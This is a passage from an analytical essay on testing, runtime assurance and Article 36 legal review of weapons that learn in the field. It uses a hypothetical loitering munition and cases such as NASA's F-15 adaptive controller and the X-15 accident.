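At 1,000 realistic trials a day, the 30,000 trials that the munition's standard requires take 30 days. If the weights change every week, each version gets at most 7,000. Even if none of those trials produces a wrongful engagement, by the 3/n bound they support only a limit of about four wrongful engagements in 10,000 encounters. After a year the team will have run 364,000 trials, more than twelve times the required number, but no single version will have had the required 30,000.

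The team could finish in a week by running about 4,300 trials a day, but by then the version would be going out of use. To have the results on the first day, the team would need to run all 30,000 trials that day. No rate of testing would be enough for a munition that changes its weights after each encounter, because each version would be replaced after encountering a single object.

The problem is much worse when each weapon in a fleet learns separately. If fifty munitions each learn from their own flights, testing all fifty recognisers takes 1.5 million trials, or just over four years at 1,000 a day. If the recognisers also change every week, there is time for only 140 trials of each version. Even if none of those trials ends in a wrongful engagement, they support an upper limit of only about one wrongful engagement in 47 encounters.

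Testers could instead choose munitions at random and spread 30,000 trials across the fleet. If the munitions stopped learning before the trials, the results would support a claim about the fleet's average error rate. But a fleet of 50 could average one error in 10,000 encounters even if one munition attacked the wrong object once in 200 encounters and the other 49 never did. Bansal and colleagues note that developers may find it too difficult to give different users different versions of a system. An army whose munitions learned separately would have different versions too, without having chosen how they differed.

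Not every trial has to happen on a test range. A recogniser shown 30 stored pictures a second could get through 30,000 in about 17 minutes. Testers would still have to work out how much of the older evidence applies to a new version.

### Running the old cases again

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that every new version must pass. Even large models can be tested this way. Sheng and Lu compared successive language models with up to nine billion parameters on sets of up to 5,000 problems. The method depends on the stored cases still resembling what the weapon will meet, and on nobody having fitted the new version to them.

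The second assumption fails easily. A recogniser with three times the permitted error rate has a 5% chance of passing a suite of 10,000 cases. If engineers train 20 such versions with independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, although none is good enough. Engineers who add the failed cases to the training data and run the same suite again weaken the test further. They can hold back cases that the training team never sees, but those cases provide weaker evidence each time engineers use them to choose between versions.

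Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to correct a recogniser without causing any regressions. Their network, built at Fujitsu, sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and they used 10,186 pictures. They altered only weights that seemed to matter for the failed pictures and not for the successful ones, and tried 66 combinations of settings ten times each. Preventing every regression on both the training and the test pictures left very few repairs, sometimes one or none. Partly hidden cars were the hardest to repair without new errors, and a munition that has to learn to recognise targets partly covered by tyres could face the same difficulty. They concluded that a developer can check known cases but will struggle to guarantee the absence of regressions on unknown ones. Failing a test suite is therefore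 a good reason to reject a version, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the version is safe.

### Simulated trials

Simulation can supply more cases than any test range. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Developers can therefore use simulation to test a complete vehicle.

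Simulated lorries are a fair test only while the recogniser makes mistakes on them about as often as on real ones, and an update can change that. The new version may rely on different details that the simulator renders badly, such as the texture of rubber. Engineers would then have to compare real and simulated results again. That should take fewer real trials than starting from nothing, though how many fewer depends on how much the recogniser has changed.

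### Credit for past safe operation

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and others have studied for years how much confidence past safe operation justifies. Their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the few beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below a certain level. Many sets of more detailed beliefs are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer, so that the assessor doesn't gain confidence from an unjustified assumption.

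*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies it to a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios with no failures, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises that to 89.9%, where it levels off. About 120 more summer scenarios without a failure would have raised it by the same amount.

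The earlier evidence therefore counted for little, even though the software stayed the same and conditions probably became easier. The target was also ten times looser than the munition's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier studies that carry evidence across a change, but those studies rely on assumptions that the change was an improvement. Engineers who have retrained a recogniser and compared it with its predecessor might be able to justify 90% confidence in that. Such confidence would be hard to justify for a munition that has trained itself on its own answers, since most of the self-adapting classifiers that Press and colleagues tested ended up less accurate than if they had never adapted.

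A related method, confidence bootstrapping, releases a system in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft as an example. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by then, while flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000. Those tests can't support a prediction for the aircraft type's whole service life, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six months with more aircraft.

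The munition could follow the same path. After 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is one in 1,000, so 100 encounters in the field would cause at most 0.1 errors on average. Once the record reaches 30,000 trials without one, the army could allow 1,000 encounters with the same limit on expected harm. This method works for a system of any size because it depends only on results, but those results must all come from one version. The record must also be accurate, and after a strike nobody may be able to tell what the munition hit.

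*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* allows that models of how failures decline over successive versions may give some confidence in a new version. Zhao and colleagues accept such models for planning but, like Butler and Finelli, reject them as a substitute for measuring the current version.

### Reusing a mathematical proof

Some software can prove a statement about every input in a defined range, whereas a test covers only the inputs that testers try. For example, it might prove that the recogniser will still call a certain picture a lorry however someone brightens or darkens its pixels within set limits. The program calculates a bound on the network's output over the whole range. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular neuron switched on and one with it off, and tries each. It continues until it has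 proved every case or found a counterexample. With n such neurons there could be 2^n cases at worst, so verifying large networks can become impractical.

Until recently, changing a network's weights meant starting the proof again. Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that starts the new proof from the old one's divisions, leaving out those that didn't help. In their small worked example, IVAN calculates three bounds, compared with nine for a proof from scratch. In experiments, it was 2.4 times faster on average for classifiers of digits and other small pictures, and 3.8 times faster for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

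Using the old proof to guide the search for a new one is the soundest way to reuse old work, because the program still has to prove the statement for the new weights. A bad update makes the search take longer but doesn't produce a false result. However, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the systematic use of such techniques on neural networks as still limited, and its own method reuses work only between questions about a single fixed network. The statements being proved are also narrow, because nobody can define "air-defence vehicle" in terms of pixels. A proof that covers small changes to 500 pictures of lorries doesn't cover a picture of another lorry.

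### Testing only the differences

An engineer who has both versions can also examine the cases where they disagree. Suppose the team runs the old and new recognisers on recordings of a million different objects, and the new one would dive at 300 that the old one left alone. Only those 300 can add wrongful engagements, so analysts need to identify 300 objects instead of a million. If 20 of them are lorries, the update has added about 0.2 wrongful engagements per 10,000 encounters. If earlier tests had shown that the old version's rate was no more than 0.7 per 10,000, the new version's upper limit is about 0.9, before allowing for chance in the count of lorries. Establishing the 0.7 limit takes about 43,000 trials without a wrongful engagement.

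The recordings have to resemble what the munition will meet next, including any new disguise. The old version also needs some margin, because every update can use up part of it. If both conditions are met, running the two versions on the same recordings lets old test results count towards the new version after a few days of analysts' work. The new version must stay unchanged long enough for someone to run it beside the old one, so the method can't be used on a munition that changes its weights between one object and the next.

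## Letting a weapon learn inside fixed limits

The main way for engineers to keep online learning despite the missing test evidence is to surround the learned component with fixed software that limits what it can make the weapon do, and to test that software instead. If the fixed software can stop every dangerous command, however the learned component changes, the software's test results stay valid after each update.

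### A trusted fallback beside the learning component

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a runtime monitor, which is separate software that watches the first controller and can switch to the second. Engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating controllers while the machines were running.

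On the loitering munition, the learning software would propose a course. Several times a second, the monitor would check whether the munition could still recover if it followed that course until the next check. If it couldn't, a fixed autopilot would take over and turn the munition back towards the middle of its permitted area. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also switches back to the original controller once the machine is safe and stable.

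The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the munition is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of its area, and the autopilot turns it by banking at 45 degrees. (All figures about the munition are again illustrative.) The radius of the turn is:

radius = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the bank angle) = 900 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 92 metres

A delay of half a second adds 15 metres, and a possible position error of 20 metres brings the total to 127, so the monitor must switch at least 127 metres from the edge. Engineers can repeat this calculation for every speed and heading. The result depends on knowing where the munition is, but not on what it has learned. If jamming raises the possible position error to 500 metres, the monitor must switch more than 600 metres from the edge. If the enemy feeds the munition false satellite signals, it may cross the edge while the monitor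 shows it well inside. In the last second of a dive, no fallback can pull the munition out, so any check on the target has to come earlier.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such limits as a complement to testing where full verification isn't feasible. They restrict what the learned controller can do without proving anything about the controller itself. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses the term "separation" for the expected benefit. The safety argument concerns the gate that accepts or rejects commands, so developers can retrain or replace the software behind it without repeating the argument. But the paper warns that a common way of certifying these gates violates the conditions for separation. For example, separation could fail if testers measure how often a gate misses dangerous commands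 using only commands from the old version, since a new version may produce dangerous commands of a different kind.

### NASA's learning flight controller

In early 2006 NASA began flying a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that changed its weights in flight. The network was meant to help the pilot after damage. Engineers simulated damage by, for example, freezing one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The network ran on a single research processor with no backup, so the main flight computers had to protect the aircraft from it.

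*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the monitors that protected an aircraft flying with an adaptive controller. The first monitor checked the aircraft against a table of limits. The wider of its two sets of limits allowed altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and vertical accelerations from −2 to 5 g. If the aircraft went outside any limit, it reverted to its conventional controls.

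In simulation, engineers made the network abruptly command and hold full movement of a control surface. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. When they tried the same fault in roll, the monitor never disconnected the network, because the sideways acceleration stayed within limits.

NASA then added a limiter that kept the network's command inside a moving window. The command could change quickly within the window, but the window moved slowly, so a command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then held the command back and signalled the network to stop learning. If the push lasted longer than a set time, between 0.10 and 0.25 seconds, the aircraft reverted to its conventional controls. With this limiter, the pitch fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

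Engineers tested the limiter by repeating a simulated manoeuvre and inserting the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They could do this because they knew the worst command the network could send, whatever its weights. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* reports that in flight the safety systems disengaged the network only after very aggressive inputs from the pilot.

The learning was less successful than the limits. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) found that learning did not consistently improve pilots' ratings when a tail surface was frozen. Pitch control generally got better, but one of the two pilots unintentionally rocked the aircraft from side to side as he tried to correct its roll. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*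 (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) reports that the average rating worsened from 4 without the network to 5 with it, where lower is better, though there were few ratings. The pilots had also been learning to fly the damaged aircraft without help, which left the network less to improve.

A limit on learning contributed to the problem. Engineers had set the network to ignore errors up to 120% of those seen in a healthy aircraft, so that it wouldn't keep adjusting itself unnecessarily. The errors in roll fell below that threshold, so the network never made a correction that, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's later calculation, would have restored a normal roll response. A lower threshold would have allowed the correction but made the network more sensitive to small errors. Burken and colleagues redesigned the controller, including its inputs and how it ignored errors, and the new version performed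 significantly better in flight than either the old one or no adaptation.

Tight limits on learning can therefore stop the munition from learning what it needs to. It also matters that people found the fault afterwards, from recorded weights, and corrected the design on the ground.

### The adaptive controller in the X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15 rocket plane broke up. The aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving such a system.

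Like the munition's autopilot, the MH-96 adjusted gains rather than the weights of a network. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised each gain until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large. This kept the aircraft's response nearly constant in thick and thin air. The system was highly reliable over 65 flights, and NASA considered it better than fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere.

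In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight. A minute after launch, an experiment that had never undergone environmental testing began to spark and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported malfunction lights, but ground controllers let the flight continue. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about 230,000 feet. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up.

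Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it. They also conclude that the adaptive system's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, which had already come out of its spin, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss of control to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions.

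Fixed upper and lower limits on the MH-96's gains did not always keep the X-15 stable. On two earlier flights the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll. NASA found that the pitch gain had been at its permitted maximum, far above the highest stable value for those flight conditions. Large commands had also saturated the electronics, hiding the small oscillations that the system used to detect excessive gain. A monitor on a learning weapon can likewise fail if its limits don't change with conditions or if it depends on a signal that the same fault can hide. The fallback also needs to be automatic, since Adams had to remember to disengage the system while struggling to control the aircraft.

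### Trying out a change and going back

A munition that learns a new way to recognise vehicles could test it before using it. The munition would carry two copies of its recogniser. The first, which engineers tested before the flight, controls when the munition dives. The second learns, then stops learning and scores the same objects without controlling anything, while software records every disagreement between the two. If the second copy passes this trial, it takes over, and the first stays in memory as a fallback.

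Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, built a prototype with many of these features at a US Navy aviation centre. They wanted software that could eventually follow activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and keep learning safely. Their system has these main parts:

- Several small networks classify each picture, and a manager (another trained network) weighs their answers by trust scores, such as how closely the picture resembles each network's training data.
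- An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, detects unfamiliar data, because it rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly.
- A runtime monitor compares the trust scores with set requirements and uses a stored test set to catch forgetting. It can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down.
- A retraining component updates the networks. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that learns.

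The active weights can replace the reserved ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards. The reserved weights must also either fail those standards or, if the user has chosen to maximise performance, do worse than the active ones. Finally, a human must approve the replacement, although a setting can turn this requirement off.

Goodman and colleagues tested the prototype on small greyscale images of digits, which they rotated and blurred with noise. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees was right every time on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of the time at 90 to 120 degrees. The autoencoder's errors rose as the rotation moved further from what it had trained on, so they could serve as a warning that the images had become unfamiliar.

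They then let the system retrain as the digits kept rotating. When the rotation increased by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. They describe a second set of trials as slower, although the steps ranged from 5 to 20 degrees. In those trials, the version that quickly replaced its training data stayed more accurate than one that did not adapt. The monitor raised an alert about the unadapted system and the one that replaced its data slowly. Each result is an average of only three runs.

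This supports using a monitor to detect unfamiliar pictures, at least on an easy task. It is weak support for letting the system retrain itself. Retraining did not help in the trials with quickly changing data, the condition most like an enemy that keeps changing its disguise. The monitor couldn't measure accuracy on live data, so it used trust scores that tended to rise and fall with accuracy. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser was overconfident, which shows how badly such a substitute can fail. Goodman and colleagues left for future work the testing of two further parts, which would predict failures and certify the system.

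An earlier project for the US Air Force and DARPA also made learning depend on the system's own uncertainty. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022) describes software that monitors its own performance and adapts only when conditions seem suitable. In one demonstration, a drone learned to recognise saloon cars and vans from the air. It gave each unfamiliar object a separate label until a human operator gave two objects the same label. This division of work is sensible, but it needs an operator in contact with the drone.

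A parallel trial in the munition also needs evidence that the second copy didn't learn from. Suppose the first copy gives a tyre-covered object a score of 0.55 and the second gives it 0.92. The software can record the disagreement, but without that evidence nothing on board can establish which is right. A controller is much easier to test this way, because the aircraft's sensors soon show whether it turned as commanded. Showing that the second copy meets the munition's standard would also take 1,500 flights, and that copy would have to stay frozen throughout.

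Going back to an earlier version is technically simple if the munition keeps the old weights in protected memory, but knowing when to do it is hard. Suppose learning has made the munition mistake one in ten tyre-laden lorries for a target. After each update it reruns 1,000 stored pictures, which takes about 33 seconds at 30 a second. If 20 of those pictures show different lorries of this kind, the chance of detecting the problem is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With two such pictures the chance is 19%, and with none it is zero.

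A return to the old version must also restore anything else that learning has changed, such as a table of remembered sightings. It also brings back that version's weaknesses, including its inability to recognise vehicles covered with tyres. If the first sign of trouble is a strike on a lorry, the return comes too late to protect the driver.

### Jammers that learn from unfamiliar radars

Learning in the field is easier to justify in electronic warfare. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) explains that existing jammers adapt slowly because they depend on a database. The jammer identifies a radar and then uses a countermeasure that engineers prepared for it, which works poorly if the radar is new or keeps changing its signal. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme aims to produce countermeasures automatically, in real time, against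 radars the jammer has never encountered. A sister programme called BLADE also applies AI to electronic warfare, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

*DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2012) describes a planned closed-loop system that would analyse a radar's signal, construct a countermeasure and then assess whether it had worked. This assessment gives the jammer something close to ground truth. If a radar loses an aircraft it has been following, the countermeasure has probably worked, and if not, the jammer can try another within seconds. An enemy could still teach the jammer a useless countermeasure by making the radar behave as if it had lost the aircraft.

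Jamming can also affect civilians. MacDonald and Nikolaienko (2026), in *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare*, report that phones in Kyiv showed their location as Peru around the time a Ukrainian jamming unit says it brought down two Russian ballistic missiles. Such effects can be dangerous, but they usually stop when the jamming stops. Fixed rules can also limit the frequencies, power and direction that a jammer uses, whatever it has learned.

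These programmes don't show that jammers in service retrain themselves. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* treats autonomous reprogramming in flight as a capability still to be created, and identifies the technologies it would need. MacDonald and Nikolaienko report that both sides in Ukraine increasingly use AI to jam and to avoid jamming, but a frozen model could do both.

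### No simple rule identifies a civilian

The F-15's limiter and the munition's boundary check work because a sensor reading and a short formula are enough to decide whether a command is safe. Engineers can write similar rules for speed, altitude, flight time and the number of strikes. A limit of 20 encounters per flight would also deal with a munition that learned to circle over busy road junctions.

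*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters for autonomous vehicles mainly check physical matters such as collisions and road boundaries. Its own filter also checks whether a command would still let the vehicle avoid restricted regions and finish its mission within its remaining budget. These checks are more ambitious, but a programmer can still define them in advance.

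No comparable rule identifies a civilian. A person carrying a long object may be a soldier with a rifle or a farmer with a pipe, and a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be surrendering. A monitor that could tell these cases apart would have to interpret images and behaviour, so it would need the same kind of learned recogniser it was supposed to check.

Using a second recogniser can still help. In one encounter:

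chance of a wrongful engagement = chance that the learning part proposes one × chance that the monitor then approves it

If the learning part proposes a wrongful dive in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor approves a tenth of those, the munition meets its standard of one in 10,000. But as the munition learns, it may propose more wrongful dives, and the monitor may be more likely to approve the new ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies Simplex to perception, favours different algorithms or types of sensor over copies because they share fewer faults. That reduces the share of wrongful dives the monitor approves, but testers would still have to measure that share again for the new mistakes.

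Testers could avoid this by assuming that the learning part might propose a dive at every object. The monitor would then have to meet the standard by itself, wrongly approving no more than one encounter in 10,000. That would make the safety argument independent of what the munition learned, but it would remove most of the benefit of learning. The munition doesn't need to learn to recognise air-defence vehicles under tyres if the frozen monitor already can, and if the monitor can't, it will block the dives that learning was supposed to make possible.

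The monitor could use simpler evidence instead, approving a dive only if the object emits a known radar signal. The learned part could then help to find and follow disguised vehicles, but the enemy could fake the signal. Alternatively, the army could restrict the munition to places where almost everything it encounters is a valid target. For the munition to meet the standard no matter what it learned, at most one in 10,000 of its encounters there could be with something other than a valid target. That might be possible in a closely watched patch of open sea, but it is unlikely in farmland.

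Learning inside fixed limits is most promising for flight control, tracking and jamming, where a simple check can bound the harm, and least convincing for choosing whom or what to attack.

### Learning only to hold fire

In 2018, William Boothby, a specialist in the law of weapons, argued that it would be acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but unacceptable for it to loosen limits that reflect the law on targeting. For cases in between, he wanted testing to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible result would comply with that law.

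The distinction correctly describes what an army should want, but one update can fit both categories. Suppose the munition never attacks anything it classifies as an ambulance. In 1,000 encounters, the old version recognises nine of ten ambulances and mistakes 50 other vehicles for ambulances. An updated version recognises all ten and mistakes only five other vehicles for ambulances. The update reduces both kinds of error, yet at least 45 vehicles lose the accidental protection they had. If some of them are lorries that the munition mistakes for air-defence vehicles, better recognition of ambulances will cause more wrongful engagements.

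A recogniser can also loosen a limit by learning, even if no rule changes, as happened when the farm lorry's score rose past the munition's fixed threshold. No one can test every possible result of that learning, which is what Boothby asks for.

Engineers can enforce a stricter version of his distinction through the design of the weapon. They keep the original recogniser frozen and let the learned part do nothing except cancel dives:

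dive = the original recogniser approves AND the learned part does not object

Learning can then prevent a dive in a single encounter but never cause one, though the protection is weaker over a whole flight. Suppose the munition would have destroyed itself on a real target at its fifth encounter, but the learned part cancels the dive and the munition goes on to meet 15 more objects. At a rate of one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from one in 2,000 such flights to one in 500. Sending the munition home after a cancelled dive would prevent this increase.

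Such a weapon can still learn to ignore real threats. If it learns that vehicles towing farm trailers are harmless, the enemy can attach trailers to its air-defence vehicles. Bystanders are no worse off, but the vehicles survive to shoot down aircraft. A commander may be able to accept that risk, because any munition of this kind sometimes returns without finding a target.

For a defensive weapon, wrongly holding fire may be more dangerous than wrongly firing. Suppose a gun that protects a base learns to ignore drones approaching along a certain valley because 30 have come that way and turned back harmlessly. If the enemy sent those 30 to train the gun, it can then send one with a bomb, and the gun will ignore it. A gun that could learn only to hold fire would therefore be unsafe for the people it protects, and a monitor that used holding fire as its fallback would have the same problem.

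A fixed limit on cancelled dives would reduce the damage. If the munition's learned part normally cancels 5 of every 100 dives that the original recogniser approves, the monitor could send the munition home and alert an analyst when the figure reaches 30. Deception that stayed below the limit would still hide some air-defence vehicles, but it could no longer hide nearly all of them unnoticed.

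## Legal review and responsibility for a weapon that changes itself

Before an army uses a learning weapon, its government must decide whether the weapon can be used lawfully. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Lawyers call this a weapons review. Each state reviews its own weapons, because a proposal during the drafting for an international body to assess them attracted little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

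Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. Reviewers have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use and can ignore possible misuse, but if a weapon learns, its expected use includes changes to the weapon itself.

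### Who must review, and by what standard

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, and the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* says they must review weapons before deploying them. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review weapons. Wood and Hamilton date the American policy to 1974. The United States denies that Article 36 is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and Israel does not call it customary law either. Buchan argues that another duty, to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, requires every state to review weapons before fielding them. That duty is narrower than Article 36, since it wouldn't require reviews during early research or checks against other branches of international law.

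States fall well short of what the treaty requires. Buchan cites a 2019 figure that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. States keep most reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they were.

A weapon that chooses its own targets needs a wider review than a rifle does. Commanders normally apply the targeting rules during an operation. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Vestner and Rossi conclude in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) that when an AI system takes part in targeting, the review must also assess compliance with these rules. Reviewers of the loitering munition would therefore need its test results on wrongful engagements.

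The law sets no error rate for reviewers to compare test results with. For human attackers, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the standard of "reasonable belief", and at least two states have written "reasonable certainty" into their rules of engagement. Neither phrase translates into a figure such as one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. Each state has to choose its own figure, then make sure the weapon continues to meet that figure while learning.

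### When learning makes a weapon legally new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. The ICRC's 2006 guide to reviews, which Buchan quotes, extends the duty to review to an existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function" and to one modified after passing review. The guide was written with human modifications in mind, but its reasoning also applies to a weapon that alters itself, because a bystander faces the same danger whether an engineer or the weapon changed the weights.

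States and scholars disagree about how large a change must be to require a new review. Britain's defence ministry says it reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Buchan requires a "material" change and rejects the view, held by some states and scholars, that AI weapons need continuous review throughout their lives. In his examples, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano borrow a similar test from an expert manual on cyber operations, under which "significant changes" require a new review but minor ones that don't affect operational effects do not. They admit that the boundary is hard to define, and they want states to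 apply greater diligence to systems that learn.

Both tests work best when somebody makes one identifiable change. The munition changes its weights hundreds of times in a flight, and perhaps none of those changes would count as material on its own. Yet between Sunday and Friday the farm lorry's score rose from 0.10 to 0.80. (These and the other figures about the munition are illustrative.) If reviewers compared each version only with the one before it, the munition could change completely without needing a new review, so they would have to compare it with the last version they approved.

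Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes a warning that online learning could make a review invalid as soon as the weapon is in use. He considers the worry valid but often overstated, because altering individual weights doesn't fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves. But small changes to many weights can together change its behaviour fundamentally. Reviewers can only find out whether a change is material by testing the changed weapon, so a legal rule that requires new tests only after material changes doesn't spare them that testing.

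### What reviewers would have to foresee

The 2023 paper on in situ learning, which separated optimising existing behaviour from acquiring new behaviour, starts from a plain reading of Article 36, under which a state reviews a weapon before adopting it. If the weapon learns in use, reviewers would need to anticipate everything in the field that might change its behaviour, predict each change, and be confident that the result would stay lawful. According to the paper, this is probably infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

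The popular alternative of reviewing the weapon periodically after deployment fits poorly with the purpose of Article 36, which is to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If lawyers examine a learned behaviour only after the weapon has acquired it, that behaviour may already have killed someone.

The paper's solution is to make every review look ahead. Each one must cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review:

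present behaviour + possible learning before the next review ⊆ behaviour the reviewers have approved

If this holds every time, the series of reviews together satisfies Article 36. The paper accepts that engineers will probably have to limit what the weapon can learn between reviews. Learning that makes the weapon more efficient without increasing legal risk wouldn't need a new review, but learning that raised the risk to civilians, or changed the type of risk, would. For example, a weapon might learn to shoot more accurately without a new review, provided it couldn't learn to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review had considered.

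This is the most convincing reading of Article 36 for a learning weapon, because it allows some learning while keeping advance review. It is also demanding, because reviewers need to know the most that a weapon could learn in a given time. That limit depends on the learning process, so no test of the present weights can establish it.

### The condition applied to the munition

The condition is easy to meet for the munition's autopilot. Its adaptive gain can move only between 0.7 and 1.5, so reviewers can examine results from the whole range and approve all of it. They don't need to predict which value ice or wind will produce.

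For the recogniser, engineers would first have to create a comparable range. Suppose they keep a frozen copy of the reviewed version on board, and fixed software prevents each flight's learning from moving any object's log-odds by more than 1.2 from where they stood at take-off. That is about the average speed at which the farm lorry's score rose over three learning flights. The munition dives at a score of 0.90, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2. Subtracting 1.2 for each learning flight gives the lowest reviewed score from which an object could become a target:

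| Learning flights before the next review | Lowest reviewed score that could rise to 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.07 |

With one learning flight between reviews, the munition still can't attack the tyre-covered vehicle, whose reviewed score was 0.55. With two flights, it can attack that vehicle, but it could also attack a lorry that scored 0.60. With four, it could attack even the farm lorry that scored 0.10.

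Suppose the army wants two learning flights between reviews. The reviewers must then assume the munition might dive at anything with a reviewed score of 0.45 or more, and check that even such a munition makes no more than one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. If it passes, the army could lower the frozen recogniser's threshold to 0.45 and hit the tyre-covered vehicle without any learning. If it fails, the reviewers can't approve the learning.

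That is a worst case, in which learning raises every object's score at once. Real learning would raise some scores and lower others, so a munition that learned within these limits might make fewer mistakes than a frozen one with a lower threshold. The reviewers could approve it if they had good evidence about which scores would rise. But an enemy can influence which scores rise by staging scenes for the munition, so the worst case is hard to dismiss.

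Frequent reviews reduce the range but add a lot of work. Testing one munition on 30,000 stored pictures takes about 17 minutes, so if fifty munitions have each learned something different, one computer needs about 14 hours every night to test them all, and the lawyers must then assess fifty sets of results before morning. The munitions must also stop learning during the tests, which means the army is already freezing and testing its weapons between flights. Learning in the air then adds only what a munition can use before it lands.

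### Faster approval

Some proposals would bring lawyers closer to the people who change the weapon. Under US Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its original legal opinion is no longer valid and the Army's National Security Law Division must write a new one. Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough argue in the Lieber Institute's account of reviews at the tactical edge that this central office can't keep pace with wartime changes. They propose that unit lawyers make preliminary reviews, that commands in the theatre of war review modifications to systems headquarters has already approved, or that a streamlined board take urgent cases first. They also want the Army to decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires another review.

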